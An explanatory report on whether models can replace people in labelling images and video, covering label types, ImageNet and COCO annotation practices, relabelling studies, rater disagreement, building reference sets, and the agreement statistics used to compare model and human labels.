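# Can machines replace people in labelling images and video?

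## What image annotation is, and who or what does it

Image annotation, or labelling, means attaching information to an image or video, such as a word, an outline, a sentence, a score or a verdict. Computer-vision systems learn from annotated images, and researchers use such images to test them. Online platforms use annotation to sort uploads and decide which to remove. For a long time people did nearly all of this work by hand. Models now do much of it, so anyone with images to label has to decide whether a model is good enough.

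Annotation jobs vary a good deal, as a single photograph can show. Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, gave a model a street scene with people, a backpack, a handbag, a car, a truck and a traffic light. Tagging the scene means listing those objects. For detection, the annotator locates each object by drawing a bounding box, an upright rectangle, as tightly as possible around it. For segmentation, the annotator makes a mask, which marks exactly which pixels belong to the truck and which to the road behind it. A caption describes the scene in a sentence. Attribute labels describe the things and people in it, such as the colour of the truck or the apparent age of a pedestrian. A rating scores the photograph for sharpness or appeal, and a policy verdict states whether it breaks a rule, such as a platform's ban on legible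 number plates. In video, the annotator also has to track the same truck from frame to frame.

Tags, boxes, masks and most captions are descriptive labels, which describe what is in the picture. A response label records how people react to it, for instance "beautiful" or "offensive". A policy label records whether it breaks a written rule. Each kind of label can be wrong for a different reason. "Truck" is wrong if the street has no truck in it, whoever wrote the label. "Beautiful" is wrong only if the people whose reactions it should record don't find the picture beautiful. A policy label can be wrong even when every viewer agrees with it, because they may all have misread the rule. Some tasks combine description and response. Treccani, in *How machines see the world*, lists attribute questions among the standard annotation tasks and gives the example of whether a scene is "cold" or "hot",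 where the answer partly records the viewer's reaction.

The terminology is not settled. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call text datasets "descriptive" if they survey annotators' own beliefs, and "prescriptive" if every annotator applies the one belief set down in the guidelines. These are close to what this report calls response labels and policy labels, respectively. They advise choosing one of the two aims before collecting any data.

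One way to label whether an image breaks a rule is to ask a descriptive question, such as whether the dog in the picture is large, and then have code apply the rule, such as a building's ban on large dogs. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this method on images of clothing, meals and pets, with 2,000 images and an invented code of rules for each category. For each image, 20 people answered yes or no on three features without seeing the rule, and any yes counted as a violation. Another 20 saw the rule and judged the violation directly. The second group found fewer violations, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and by less than 8 for clothing. Telling the first group what setting the judgement was for did not close the gap, and models trained on the feature answers also reported too many violations. The rules were short and made up,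 so the size of the gap may not carry over to a real platform, but a model that describes pictures perfectly could still report too many violations.

### The people

The PASCAL VOC benchmark of 2010 had 19,737 images and 20 kinds of object, few enough for a small group to label. The ImageNet challenge of the same year had 1,461,406 images and 1,000 kinds of object. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues write in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) that ImageNet's makers handled that many images by using Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where anyone can post small paid tasks.

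ImageNet's creators took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and queried image search engines for each one in several languages. Workers then saw a batch of the results beside a definition and a link to Wikipedia, and verified which images contained the object. An image was included if a convincing majority said yes. At least ten people voted on a first sample of images in each category, and the pattern of their agreement determined how many votes the rest needed. Images of Burmese cats might need five voters, while images of cats in general might need fewer. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the test images and found five errors, but later audits have found much higher error rates. Part of the reason is the question workers were asked. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that they only confirmed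 that a proposed object was present, and were not asked what else was in the image.

COCO (Common Objects in Context) focused on cluttered everyday scenes. In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) split the labelling into stages. For each image, eight workers tagged the objects by dragging icons onto them, and eight workers marked every instance with a cross. One worker then traced each object's outline, and three to five others judged the tracing. Tracers first had to pass a training task, which only about a third of candidates did. The project covered 2.5 million objects in 328,000 images and took more than 70,000 hours. Each image also got five written captions.

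At the tagging stage, COCO counted an object as present if any one of eight workers marked it, whereas ImageNet had required a majority. A majority rule protects precision, the share of assigned labels that are right, while COCO's rule protects recall, the share of true cases that annotators find. Lin and colleagues could accept the false alarms because later stages removed them. When seven of the paper's co-authors did the tagging as experts, the eight pooled crowd workers found more of the objects than any single expert did. If each worker has an even chance of noticing an object, all eight miss it with probability 0.5⁸, about 0.4%. This assumes that the misses are independent, which is not true of a tiny half-hidden object that everybody overlooks. "As good as a person" is therefore an ambiguous standard, since a model might do better than one worker but worse than eight pooled together.

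Crowd work is cheap and anonymous. *Visual Genome* (2016), a dataset of densely described images, used more than 33,000 workers, 93% of them in the United States, and priced tasks so that someone working without a break could earn $6 to $8 an hour. For *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023), 662 workers tagged COCO's training images again in four days in January 2022, for about $9.92 an hour. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, calls this labour "ghost work", a term from the anthropologist Gray and the computer scientist Suri. Treccani notes that a client can refuse payment without giving a reason, and that some workers respond by clicking at random or writing scripts to do the tasks. Clients guard against this by including images with known answers, having workers check one another, or comparing several labels for each image.

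Trained staff usually do the labelling when the work is steady and the rulebook is long, as in content moderation. They apply the same rules every day, but with practice they also develop rules of their own. Treccani quotes Adela Barriuso, an annotator who has labelled more than 250,000 objects, who never labelled anything behind a closed window and admitted that she wasn't sure this was right. Her labels would be very consistent, and a model trained on them would also learn to ignore objects behind closed windows.

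Some images need subject experts to label them because ordinary eyesight isn't enough. To check ImageNet's wildlife pictures, *Bugs in the Data* (2022) recruited specialists by location, seniority and field and paid them roughly $50 an hour, about five times what crowd workers earned in the COCO exercise.

### The models

An automated annotator is any model whose output is used as a label in place of a person's. Most of these labels come from four families of models, all trained at some stage on data that people produced.

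Object detectors draw boxes around objects and name each one, usually from a fixed list. In *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), a neural network turns the pixels into a grid of features. A smaller network slides over the grid and considers nine template boxes at each position, in three sizes and three shapes. It scores each template on whether it holds an object and adjusts the edges, and then another part of the system names what is inside the best candidates. Training the system requires reference boxes that somebody has already drawn. Each template is compared with them by overlap, which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A template counts as a hit if its overlap with a reference box exceeds 0.7, or if no other template overlaps that reference box more. It counts as a miss if its overlap is under 0.3 for every reference box. Detectors have become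 much faster since, and some accept categories typed in as text. But *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) still measures the accuracy of its new detector family mainly on COCO, which crowd workers labelled more than a decade ago.

Image-text matching models need no boxes. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, another does the same for text, and training makes the two lists more similar for real pairs and less similar for mismatched ones, in batches of 32,768 pairs. To label a picture, the user writes a sentence for each category, such as "A photo of a truck", and CLIP picks the sentence whose numbers are closest to the image's. The best version scored 76.2% on ImageNet,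 level with a well-known earlier network, without using any of the 1.28 million crowd-labelled training images. People also wrote the text CLIP learned from, but they were writing captions and web pages for their own purposes. As a result, the wording of the category matters a lot. Given only the word "crane", for example, the model can't tell whether the bird or the machine is meant.

Promptable segmentation models produce masks for whatever objects the user specifies. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of the same name that takes a short noun phrase, an example box, or both, and outlines every matching object in an image or short video, keeping each one's identity from frame to frame. One component estimates the probability that the concept appears in the picture at all, others estimate how well each region matches if it does, and a region's final score is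 the product of the two. To build the training data, people first accepted or rejected masks that a model had proposed, for 4.3 million image-phrase pairs. Carion and colleagues then trained a language model on those decisions to do the checking, and moved the human annotators to the cases that failed, which roughly doubled the rate of annotation.

Vision-language models, which papers also call multimodal large language models, take images and text as input and answer in text. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) mostly follows a recipe in which an image encoder stays fixed while the rest of the system learns to use its output, first from captioned images and then from questions and answers about images. The captions vary in detail, averaging 9.8 words in one common set scraped from the web and 169 in another.

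The way a question is put to such a model changes the labels it gives. Xie and colleagues asked the open model Qwen3-VL about their street photograph in three ways. Asked an open question, it answered "van" and "banner", which were reasonable but not on the dataset's list. Given the list, it named the truck but also a bus that wasn't there. Asked a yes-or-no question about each object, it correctly left out the bus but missed the truck. Their explanation is that when a model writes a list, each word depends on the words before it, so when the visual evidence is weak, naming one object makes the model more likely to name others that often appear with it. Separate questions remove this effect, so the model misses faint objects.

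### What "replace" can mean

In the most literal sense, a machine replaces people if it produces the same labels they would have. Comparing the two sets of labels item by item, Xie and colleagues put the plain model's tags at about 50% to 80% of human quality. The model did well on common objects like cars, and badly on rare or ambiguous ones like "marker" and "tape".

Often, though, labels are only used to train another model, and what matters is downstream performance, or how well that model does its own task. The same machine-made tags did far better on this measure, and models trained on them reached over 90% of the performance of models trained on human tags. Carion and colleagues found something similar when they held food and drink out of SAM 3's training and then taught it the subject with machine-checked masks alone. The result was slightly worse than training on human-checked masks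 at first, but caught up as the data grew. No person had labelled that food data, but the checking models had been trained on people's decisions about other subjects. Scattered labelling mistakes probably affect a trained model less than they affect a biologist's count of the animals in the pictures, because training evens them out to some extent and the biologist uses the labels directly.

Replacing people can also mean giving a machine the authority to decide. In SAM 3's pipeline, a mask that passes the automatic checks can enter the dataset without a person looking at it, so the model already has that authority over a great many outlines, though each one matters little. A policy label matters more because it may lead a platform to remove someone's post, and Balagopalan and colleagues stress that such a judgement must be justified by reference to the rule. Accuracy is relevant to who should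 have this authority, but even if a model matched human moderators on every item in a test, the platform would still have to decide who writes the rule, who hears appeals and who answers for mistakes.

The first reason to automate annotation is cost. *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) reports, based on COCO's timings, that a person needs about 79 seconds to trace one object and roughly 7 to draw a box around it. Xie and colleagues estimate that machine tagging can cost as little as a thousandth of human tagging, with most of that going to computing time. In moderation, another reason is to protect the people who do the work. Someone who decides whether a video shows torture or child abuse has to watch it, and repeated exposure to such material can do lasting psychological harm. Even a model that removes only the clearest cases and leaves the rest to people spares them some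 of that viewing.

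## Deciding what counts as a correct label

Testing an automated annotator means comparing its labels with reference labels, which the tester treats as correct. If the reference labels are wrong, the test can fail a good model or pass a bad one. For over a decade, researchers have compared models on ImageNet's validation set, which has 50,000 images with one label each. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all of these images and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. If they are right, a model that labelled every image correctly would agree with at most 88% of the original labels. EVA-02, one of the strongest models trained on ImageNet, agrees with 90.7%, so it must be repeating some of the mistakes.

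### How human labels go wrong

Some wrong labels are simple mistakes. One validation image is labelled "pier" but shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) traces many errors to the yes-or-no question that ImageNet's workers answered, which easily let through pictures that the search engine had matched to the wrong word.

Other labels are true but incomplete. A picture labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a T-shirt, all of which are ImageNet categories. Volkov and colleagues found objects from more than one category in 33.3% of the images. The official label usually depended on the search that had turned up the picture, so a model that correctly answers "desk" is marked wrong. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes an earlier review of the errors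 that strong models still made on such images. Nearly half were valid alternative labels, though reviewers could also quickly spot many real mistakes.

Categories can also overlap. ImageNet has both "laptop" and "notebook computer". It also has both "sunglass", which WordNet defines as a lens for lighting fires, and "sunglasses", but the pictures in both categories show sunglasses. Seashores and lakeshores often look the same in a photograph, as do the interiors of libraries and bookshops. In these cases even a careful labeller can't tell which label is "right", and the only fix is to merge the categories or accept either one.

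Labels can also be wrong because the labellers lack expertise. ImageNet includes 24 breeds of terrier, which ordinary crowd workers can't be expected to tell apart. It also labels one desert snake a Saharan horned viper, and Volkov and colleagues identified it as a sidewinder only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. More votes don't help much here, because majority voting cancels out mistakes that people make independently but doesn't remove those they all share. Volkov and colleagues cite a study of fine-grained categories in which one expert's label was better than the average of ten crowd labels.

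Finally, a picture may not show enough to determine the correct label. Two ImageNet photographs show white cream on somebody's skin. The beach in one suggests sunscreen, and what looks like a festival in the background of the other suggests body paint, but either label could be correct for either picture.

Estimates of how many labels are wrong, and of how many images have several valid labels, vary widely. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites an error rate of 5.83% for ImageNet, from a project in which crowd workers reviewed only the labels that an algorithm had flagged, so the figure excludes errors the algorithm missed. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* gives an error rate of about 20%. The share of images with several valid labels ranges from 11.0% to 21.6% in four earlier relabelling projects, well below the 33.3% that Volkov and colleagues report. They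 attribute the higher figure to their original instructions, which asked annotators to label every visible object.

### What corrected labels do to a model's score

At an earlier stage of the same relabelling project, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects models' scores. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, they relabelled 31,250 validation images in 625 categories, leaving out most of the wildlife that only specialists can name. Of these images, 57.8% had one valid label, 37.9% needed several, and 4.3% had none. The researchers then scored the same models against both the old and the new labels, counting an answer as right if it matched any valid label.

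| Model | How it learned | Original labels | New labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | Vision-language model | 37.1% | 47.9% | +10.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Vision-language model | 62.0% | 70.6% | +8.6 |
| GPT-4o | Vision-language model | 76.4% | 82.4% | +6.0 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | Image-text matching | 84.1% | 87.1% | +3.0 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Trained on ImageNet's labels | 88.2% | 88.9% | +0.7 |
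| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet's labels | 90.1% | 90.0% | −0.1 |

Models that had learned less from ImageNet's own labels gained more when those labels were corrected. EVA-02 learned from ImageNet's training images, whose labels came from the same process as the validation labels. It could therefore learn patterns in that labelling, such as which of several objects usually gets named, or which animals usually get the wrong name. After the correction, about 5.7% of the images had a valid EVA-02 answer newly marked right, and about 5.8% had an answer that repeated a bad label newly marked wrong. Its overall score therefore barely changed. GPT-4o, which had not learned these patterns, gained on about 9.6% of the images and lost on 3.6%. EVA-02 still scored higher, but its lead shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7.

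One reason to be careful with these gains is that the scoring rule counted every answer as correct on the 4.3% of images with no valid label, which helps models that had been losing points on them. Volkov and colleagues dropped such images when they later scored models on all 1,000 categories, and the pattern held: GPT-5.4 gained 5.1 points, Gemma 4 gained 5.4, and EVA-02 gained 0.05.

The other reason is that the annotators were shown a model's top 20 predictions for each image, to spare them from memorising 1,000 categories. Kisel and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the labels, and the bias would presumably favour models that make similar predictions. It probably doesn't explain the whole effect, which also appeared on 159 pictures of weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets labelled by an outside expert. More than half of the original "weasel" labels were wrong, and nearly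 all the "black-footed ferrets" were domestic ferrets. With the expert's labels, GPT-4o rose from 64.2% to 84.3% and overtook EVA-02, which rose from 73.6% to 80.5%, although the sample is small.

#### The answer format

The form of the question can change a score even more than the labels do. Kisel and colleagues gave GPT-4o 625 images, one from each category, and asked it to pick the original label from four options. It did so 99.6% of the time when the three wrong options were random, and 90.7% of the time when they were labels that EVA-02 often confuses with the right one. When it had to choose from all 1,000 category names, it picked the original label 74.7% of the time. The 99.6% includes wrong labels, since the relabelling had rejected the original label for at least 55 of the 625 images. GPT-4o chose these wrong labels because the alternatives were absurd.

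Models also give answers that aren't on the list. LLaVA-OneVision did this for 27% of the images. It scored 43.4% when the researchers counted those answers as errors, and 52.7% when they replaced each with the listed name closest to it in meaning. It scored 62.0% when they let it describe the main object freely and then matched its words to a category. On the smaller sample, it scored 42.6% when asked for a category's name, but only 7.7% when asked for its number.

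The order of the images also affects a model's score. When Kisel and colleagues sent GPT-4o ten images per request, it agreed with the original labels 75.8% of the time if the images were shuffled and 86.0% if all ten came from the same category, because it tended to give the whole batch one label. Testing a model on folders sorted by category will therefore overstate its accuracy. The test should use the same question, list of labels and batch size as the real job, with the images in random order.

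#### The second pass

The annotators then re-examined the 2,972 images whose original label they had replaced with one or more others. For each image, they saw four candidate answers in random order, without being told the source of each: the original label, their own team's first-pass label, GPT-4o's answer and SigLIP 2's answer. Where GPT-4o had disagreed with the first-pass label, they adopted its answer or added it to theirs in about half of the cases. They now judged the first-pass label completely wrong for 50.6% of the disputed images with a single label.

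The annotators were trained and had discussed the definitions with one another, so the result is strong evidence of how unreliable a single careful pass can be. It is weaker evidence of GPT-4o's general accuracy, because the images were unusually hard and a plausible suggestion can sway a reviewer even when nobody knows who made it. In the other half of the disputes, the annotators did not adopt the model's answer. Volkov and colleagues conclude from the same exercise that such models are capable annotators but far from a reliable replacement for people.

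### When disagreement is information

Even careful people given clear definitions disagree about some pictures. Dataset builders usually take a majority vote and discard the other answers. In 2019 Peterson and colleagues published CIFAR-10H, a dataset that keeps them. It contains about 50 people's labels for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten categories such as frog, cat, deer and truck.

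Most of these images are easy. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) notes that annotators were unanimous on more than 80% of them, and according to *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (2022), only about 5% of the votes for an average image go to labels other than the most popular one. The disagreement is concentrated in the rest. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) shows a frog that most people labelled correctly, a cat that a majority labelled correctly but a sizeable minority did not, and a deer on which the annotators didn't agree at all.

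Recording how people split between labels changes what counts as a good score. Suppose 30 of 50 people call a blurry animal a cat and 20 call it a dog. The majority label is "cat", but a person picked at random from the 50 has only a 60% chance of agreeing with it. A model that agrees with the majority on 60% of such images does as well as a typical person, although it would look poor on a test with one "correct" label per image. If the model gives probabilities, the tester can compare them directly with the human split and mark down a model that is 99% sure of "cat" for overconfidence.

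The full set of answers is also useful for training. *How many labelers do you have?* trained classifiers on CIFAR-10H with one to 45 labels per image. More labels reduced errors, but less so when the classifier learned only from the majority vote than when it learned from every individual answer.

Asking fifty people to label each image is expensive, and later work suggests that far fewer may be enough. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) trained models on the answers of 5, 10, 25 or 50 people and measured how far the models' probabilities were from the human ones. The error was 0.586 with five people and 0.563 with fifty, and it was lowest with 25, so most of the extra answers made little difference. Another way to use fewer people is to collect more information from each one. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022), annotators gave their own probabilities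 for the likely categories and marked the ones they thought impossible. The resulting labels came close to CIFAR-10H's with far fewer annotators.

Some disagreement is carelessness and doesn't deserve this treatment. One way to tell is to check whether the disagreement is concentrated on certain items or certain people. If independent groups split over the same items, the items are probably ambiguous. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found this pattern in text labelling, where 165 crowd workers disagreed most about the texts that also divided other people or language models. But the crowd workers agreed less with the other human annotators on every kind of task, which looks more like noise. If one worker disagrees with everybody on both easy and hard items, the worker is the more likely cause. If a clearer definition removes the disagreement, the problem was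 the instructions.

How to handle the remaining disagreement depends on the kind of label. The label on the CIFAR picture is descriptive, and the animal was a deer regardless of the votes. The votes record what people could make out in a tiny image, which is useful for predicting how people will see it, but a larger version of the photograph or a note from the photographer is more useful for identifying the animal than another 50 votes. For a response label, the split itself is the result to record. If 40% of people find a picture offensive, a reference label of "not offensive" discards what the survey was meant to measure, particularly where judgements of harm differ between groups. A policy label should have one answer because the rule is supposed to settle it. A split there means that somebody has misread the rule or that the rule is unclear, and whoever owns the rule should decide which.

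### Building a reference set

The first step is to write definitions, which should be based on the images. Volkov and colleagues had their annotators look through each category before labelling anything, because the names were often misleading. WordNet defines one category as the grain-bearing head of a cereal plant, but almost all its images showed corn on the cob or other corn. The annotators then entered a working definition in a shared table. Where one category contained another, they chose the more specific one. They marked toys, drawings and reflections with separate tags, which settled questions like whether a toy gun is a gun.

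Definitions also have to state what to leave out. The original rule, to label every visible object, failed for objects a few dozen pixels wide that annotators could recognise only by zooming in and guessing from the surroundings. The team changed the rule to cover only objects that a viewer notices at once. Because they had already studied ImageNet's flaws, they had expected to write the guidelines in advance, but new edge cases kept turning up and they revised the rules throughout. A project should therefore plan for a second round of labelling with the final definitions. Somebody should also check the definitions, because a mistake in one affects every image in its category.

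The next job is to find and train the annotators. Volkov and colleagues used seven, gave them deliberately difficult practice categories, and let them start only when their work met a set standard. Afterwards, the researchers occasionally gave several annotators the same images without telling them, to see whether they still agreed. Projects that use crowd workers rely more on automatic checks. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025) required its image labellers to score 85% on an entry exam and limited them to 200 tasks a day. About one task in ten was a hidden test with a known answer, and anyone who answered in under a second was temporarily blocked.

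Such checks can cost less than skipping them. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a text-labelling study, the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of their 41 crowd workers but still pay all of them, which raised the cost of 100 usable labels from $40.98 to $93.33. The same number of labels from local students cost $68.75. The students were also more accurate in a small pilot, though the difference could have been chance.

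Several raters should then label each image without seeing one another's answers. If the labels will be used to test models, at least some should come from people who haven't seen any model's suggestions, or the test will favour models that make similar suggestions. The project should keep every individual answer, since nobody can tell from a majority label how the raters were split.

Someone then has to decide which labels are correct. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* used a second group of people, who saw all the labels that an earlier group had often selected for an image, gave one label to each distinct object, and identified the main object. The annotators in the Volkov project had a "not sure" button, discussed hard cases with the researchers in a group chat, and consulted iNaturalist, a site with expert-verified wildlife photographs. They were not wildlife experts, however.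 They were also all European, which the project lists as a weakness for categories such as the abaya, a robe worn in parts of the Muslim world.

Errors that survive adjudication can spread beyond the original dataset. Volkov and colleagues examined six newer test sets that reuse ImageNet's categories with different pictures. Among images that two quite different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, labelled the same way, they counted how often the official label contradicted both. On the relabelled ImageNet, this happened for 2% to 5% of the images, depending on which categories they included. On the newer sets, it happened 1.7 to 5.8 times as often. This is an estimate, because two models can make the same mistake, but it suggests that thousands of images in those sets are mislabelled.

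### Checking that the human labels are human

A crowd worker can now show a picture to a chatbot and copy its answer. This is especially harmful in a reference set, because a model will look accurate if some of the "human" labels came from a similar model. Contractors who work directly for AI companies do it too. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that several of OpenAI's contractors had lost their jobs for it.

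The most direct evidence of how common this is comes from Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research studies. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) compared the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 workers with their 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. Workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of the submissions, and the rate had not risen over time. Although 68% of the workers had used it for a submission at least once, 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. All 408 used ChatGPT every week, which may raise the estimate, but the histories don't cover other chatbots, which lowers it.

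The platform makes a large difference. In the summer of 2025, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) ran the same short survey on Prolific and on Mechanical Turk, the marketplace that ImageNet's makers used, with about 50 people in each group. It flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk for pasting in long answers from elsewhere or admitting they used AI. The survey asked for written answers, which may explain why even the Prolific figure is well above 1%.

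Fully automated responses seem to be rarer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covers a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 providers, but around 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and built the detector. The political scientist Sean Westwood, who earlier showed that chatbots could get through online surveys, objects that outsiders can't check the detector.

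None of these studies gives a separate rate for image labelling. Drawing a box by hand is probably quicker than asking a chatbot to do it, so chatbot use is likely to be most common for captions and other written descriptions.

Precautions against crowd workers using AI help only to a degree. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI use, and most of those 44 had expected it and taken precautions. Asking workers not to use AI may work on a good platform. When Xu and Malkin asked this of 50 people on Prolific, they detected no AI use. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked poorly. At least 27.5% of the participants there still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions.

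Software can catch some of the rest. Prolific reports 98.7% precision for its own check, which is based on behaviour such as pasting and switching tabs. But the check covers only open-ended questions. Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, as most image labels do. Researchers also approved payment for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, so workers risked little by getting help. Because a few workers produce most of these submissions, Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking each worker's quality across many studies.

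Hidden test items are another option, if they are easy for people and hard for machines. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a comparison in which 98% of Prolific participants and 17% of AI agents passed a video-based attention check. An image-labelling project could build its own checks from pictures that people read correctly and current models get wrong, but it would have to keep replacing them as the models improve.

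## Testing a model against human annotators

Once a team has reference labels, it can run the model on the same images and compare the two sets of labels. The result predicts how well the model will do on the real job only if the images are a random sample of the images in that job. The sample must also contain enough of the rare cases that matter. If 5% of uploads show a weapon, 100 random uploads will include about five, which is too few to distinguish a model that finds half of all weapons from one that finds nearly all of them. The team can add more weapon images, but must then score them separately or weight the results to match the real proportions.

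Each image needs blind labels from at least three people. The tester uses other images to choose a model version, a prompt and an image size, then freezes them. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of grading students' written answers, illustrates the risk of choosing after the test instead. For 90 of 103 grading criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt passed a test for replacing human graders. But only 42% of the 5,787 combinations passed, so picking the winner for each criterion afterwards makes the results look much better than choosing a combination in advance. Some of the winners may have passed by luck. If 20 useless prompts each have an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

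The tester should fix the passing score before seeing any results, because a model nearly always looks good on some measure. The passing score should specify the category and the kind of error, for example "finds at least 80% of weapons, and at least three in four flags are right". The exact numbers depend on how serious a missed weapon is compared with a wrongly flagged film still.

The last step is to run the model once and score each category separately, because a good overall score can hide a failure in one category. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of image generators, used a vision-language model as an extra rater. In four of five experiments, the model agreed with an individual person about as often as two people agreed with each other. In the fifth, it labelled 53 of 114 stick-like objects as clear baseball bats, although the human raters no longer recognised a bat in any of them. The outcome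 of interest appeared in 37.5% of the images using the model's labels, compared with 87.5% using the human labels.

A model's scores can also differ between groups of raters. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) examined ratings of whether chatbot conversations were safe. Four models passed a replacement test when the researchers pooled all the raters, but when they tested 13 demographic groups separately, three of the four failed among Latinx raters.

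### What each score hides

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 images show a weapon. The model flags 30 images and is right about 20 of them. It has found 20 of the images with weapons, missed 30, raised 10 false alarms and correctly left 940 images unflagged.

| Measure | Formula | Weapon example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct labels ÷ all images | 960 ÷ 1,000 = 96% |
| Precision | correct flags ÷ all flags | 20 ÷ 30 = 67% |
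| Recall | correct flags ÷ all weapon images | 20 ÷ 50 = 40% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) | (0.96 − 0.923) ÷ (1 − 0.923) = 0.48 |

The model's accuracy of 96% is only one percentage point higher than the score of a model that never flags anything. Precision does not count the 30 missed weapons. A model can reach 100% recall by flagging every image, because recall does not count false alarms. F1 combines precision and recall, but it gives missed weapons and false alarms equal weight and does not count the 940 images that the model correctly left unflagged.

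Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance. The model flags 3% of the images and the reference labels mark 5%. If the two were unrelated, they would both mark 0.15% of the images and both leave 92.15% unmarked, so they would agree on about 92.3%. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The model's kappa is 0.48, about halfway between the two.

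But kappa doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. A second model, tested on 1,000 images of which 30 show a weapon, might flag 50 images, 20 of them correctly. It would have the same accuracy, F1 and kappa as the first model, but its precision would be 40% and its recall 67%. A platform would probably prefer the second model if a human reviews every flag, but might prefer the first if it deletes flagged posts automatically.

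Precision and kappa also depend on prevalence, the share of images that really show a weapon. Suppose the first model is used on a platform where that share is 0.5% instead of 5%. It still finds 40% of the weapons and still flags about 1% of harmless images, but its precision drops from 67% to 16% and its kappa from 0.48 to 0.22.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled at random. It is also about 0.48 for the weapon labels. As *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) notes, alpha works for any number of raters and tolerates missing judgements, which suits crowd work. In that study, people who checked proposed answers to questions about images gave the same verdict 98.3% of the time, but alpha was 0.86. These figures imply that they would have agreed about 88% of the time by chance.

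Raw agreement can be especially misleading when one answer dominates. For *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), three people sorted 127 wrong answers by vision-language models into genuine errors and faults in the test question. Each pair of people agreed on 87% to 92% of the items, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.53 to 0.74. Claude Opus 4.6, given the same task, agreed with the human majority on 84.3% of items. The majority had called 107 of the 127 items genuine errors, so a rater who always gave that answer would also have scored 84.3%.

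Correcting for chance agreement can be misleading when a label is very rare. If two raters each flag one of 100 images, but not the same one, they agree on 98% of the images, yet their kappa is slightly below zero. For this reason, *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026) used Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and comes to 0.98 in this example. Neither number is much use without the underlying counts, so a report should include them.

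For numerical ratings, a tester should check the level of the scores as well as their order. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), GPT-4o scored four models' descriptions of scientific figures on a 100-point scale. Its ranking of the models was close to the human one, with a correlation of 0.80, but its scores averaged 9 to 26 points below the human scores, depending on which model wrote the description. Two people typically differed by 7.6 points. GPT-4o's scores might be good enough for ranking, but not for discarding every description that scores below 70.

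### Why human agreement sets the bar

People disagree about some images, such as the blurry animal that only 30 of 50 people called a cat, so it is fairer to compare a model with a typical person than with a perfect score. On the CIFAR-10H photographs that Omar and colleagues used, the average person matched the official label 94% of the time, so a model has to reach that score.

The agreement to expect between a model and people differs a lot between tasks, because people agree with one another more on some tasks than on others. Omar and colleagues measured an alpha among people of 0.88 for CIFAR-10H's labels of animals and vehicles in photographs, 0.87 for expert judgements of captions, 0.51 for facial expressions and 0.12 for preferences between generated images. An alpha of 0.5 between a model and people would therefore be poor for CIFAR-10H but normal for facial expressions. Testers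 should first measure how well people agree with one another on the same images, using the same statistic.

*From Images to Tasks* (Ye, Counts and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o mini with two human annotators on a text-labelling job. The annotators read summaries of 200 conversations in which users had uploaded images to Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and labelled the abilities that each task required. Their labels matched each other with an F1 of 0.783. The model's labels matched theirs with F1 scores of 0.763 and 0.773, so it was almost as close to each person as they were to each other.

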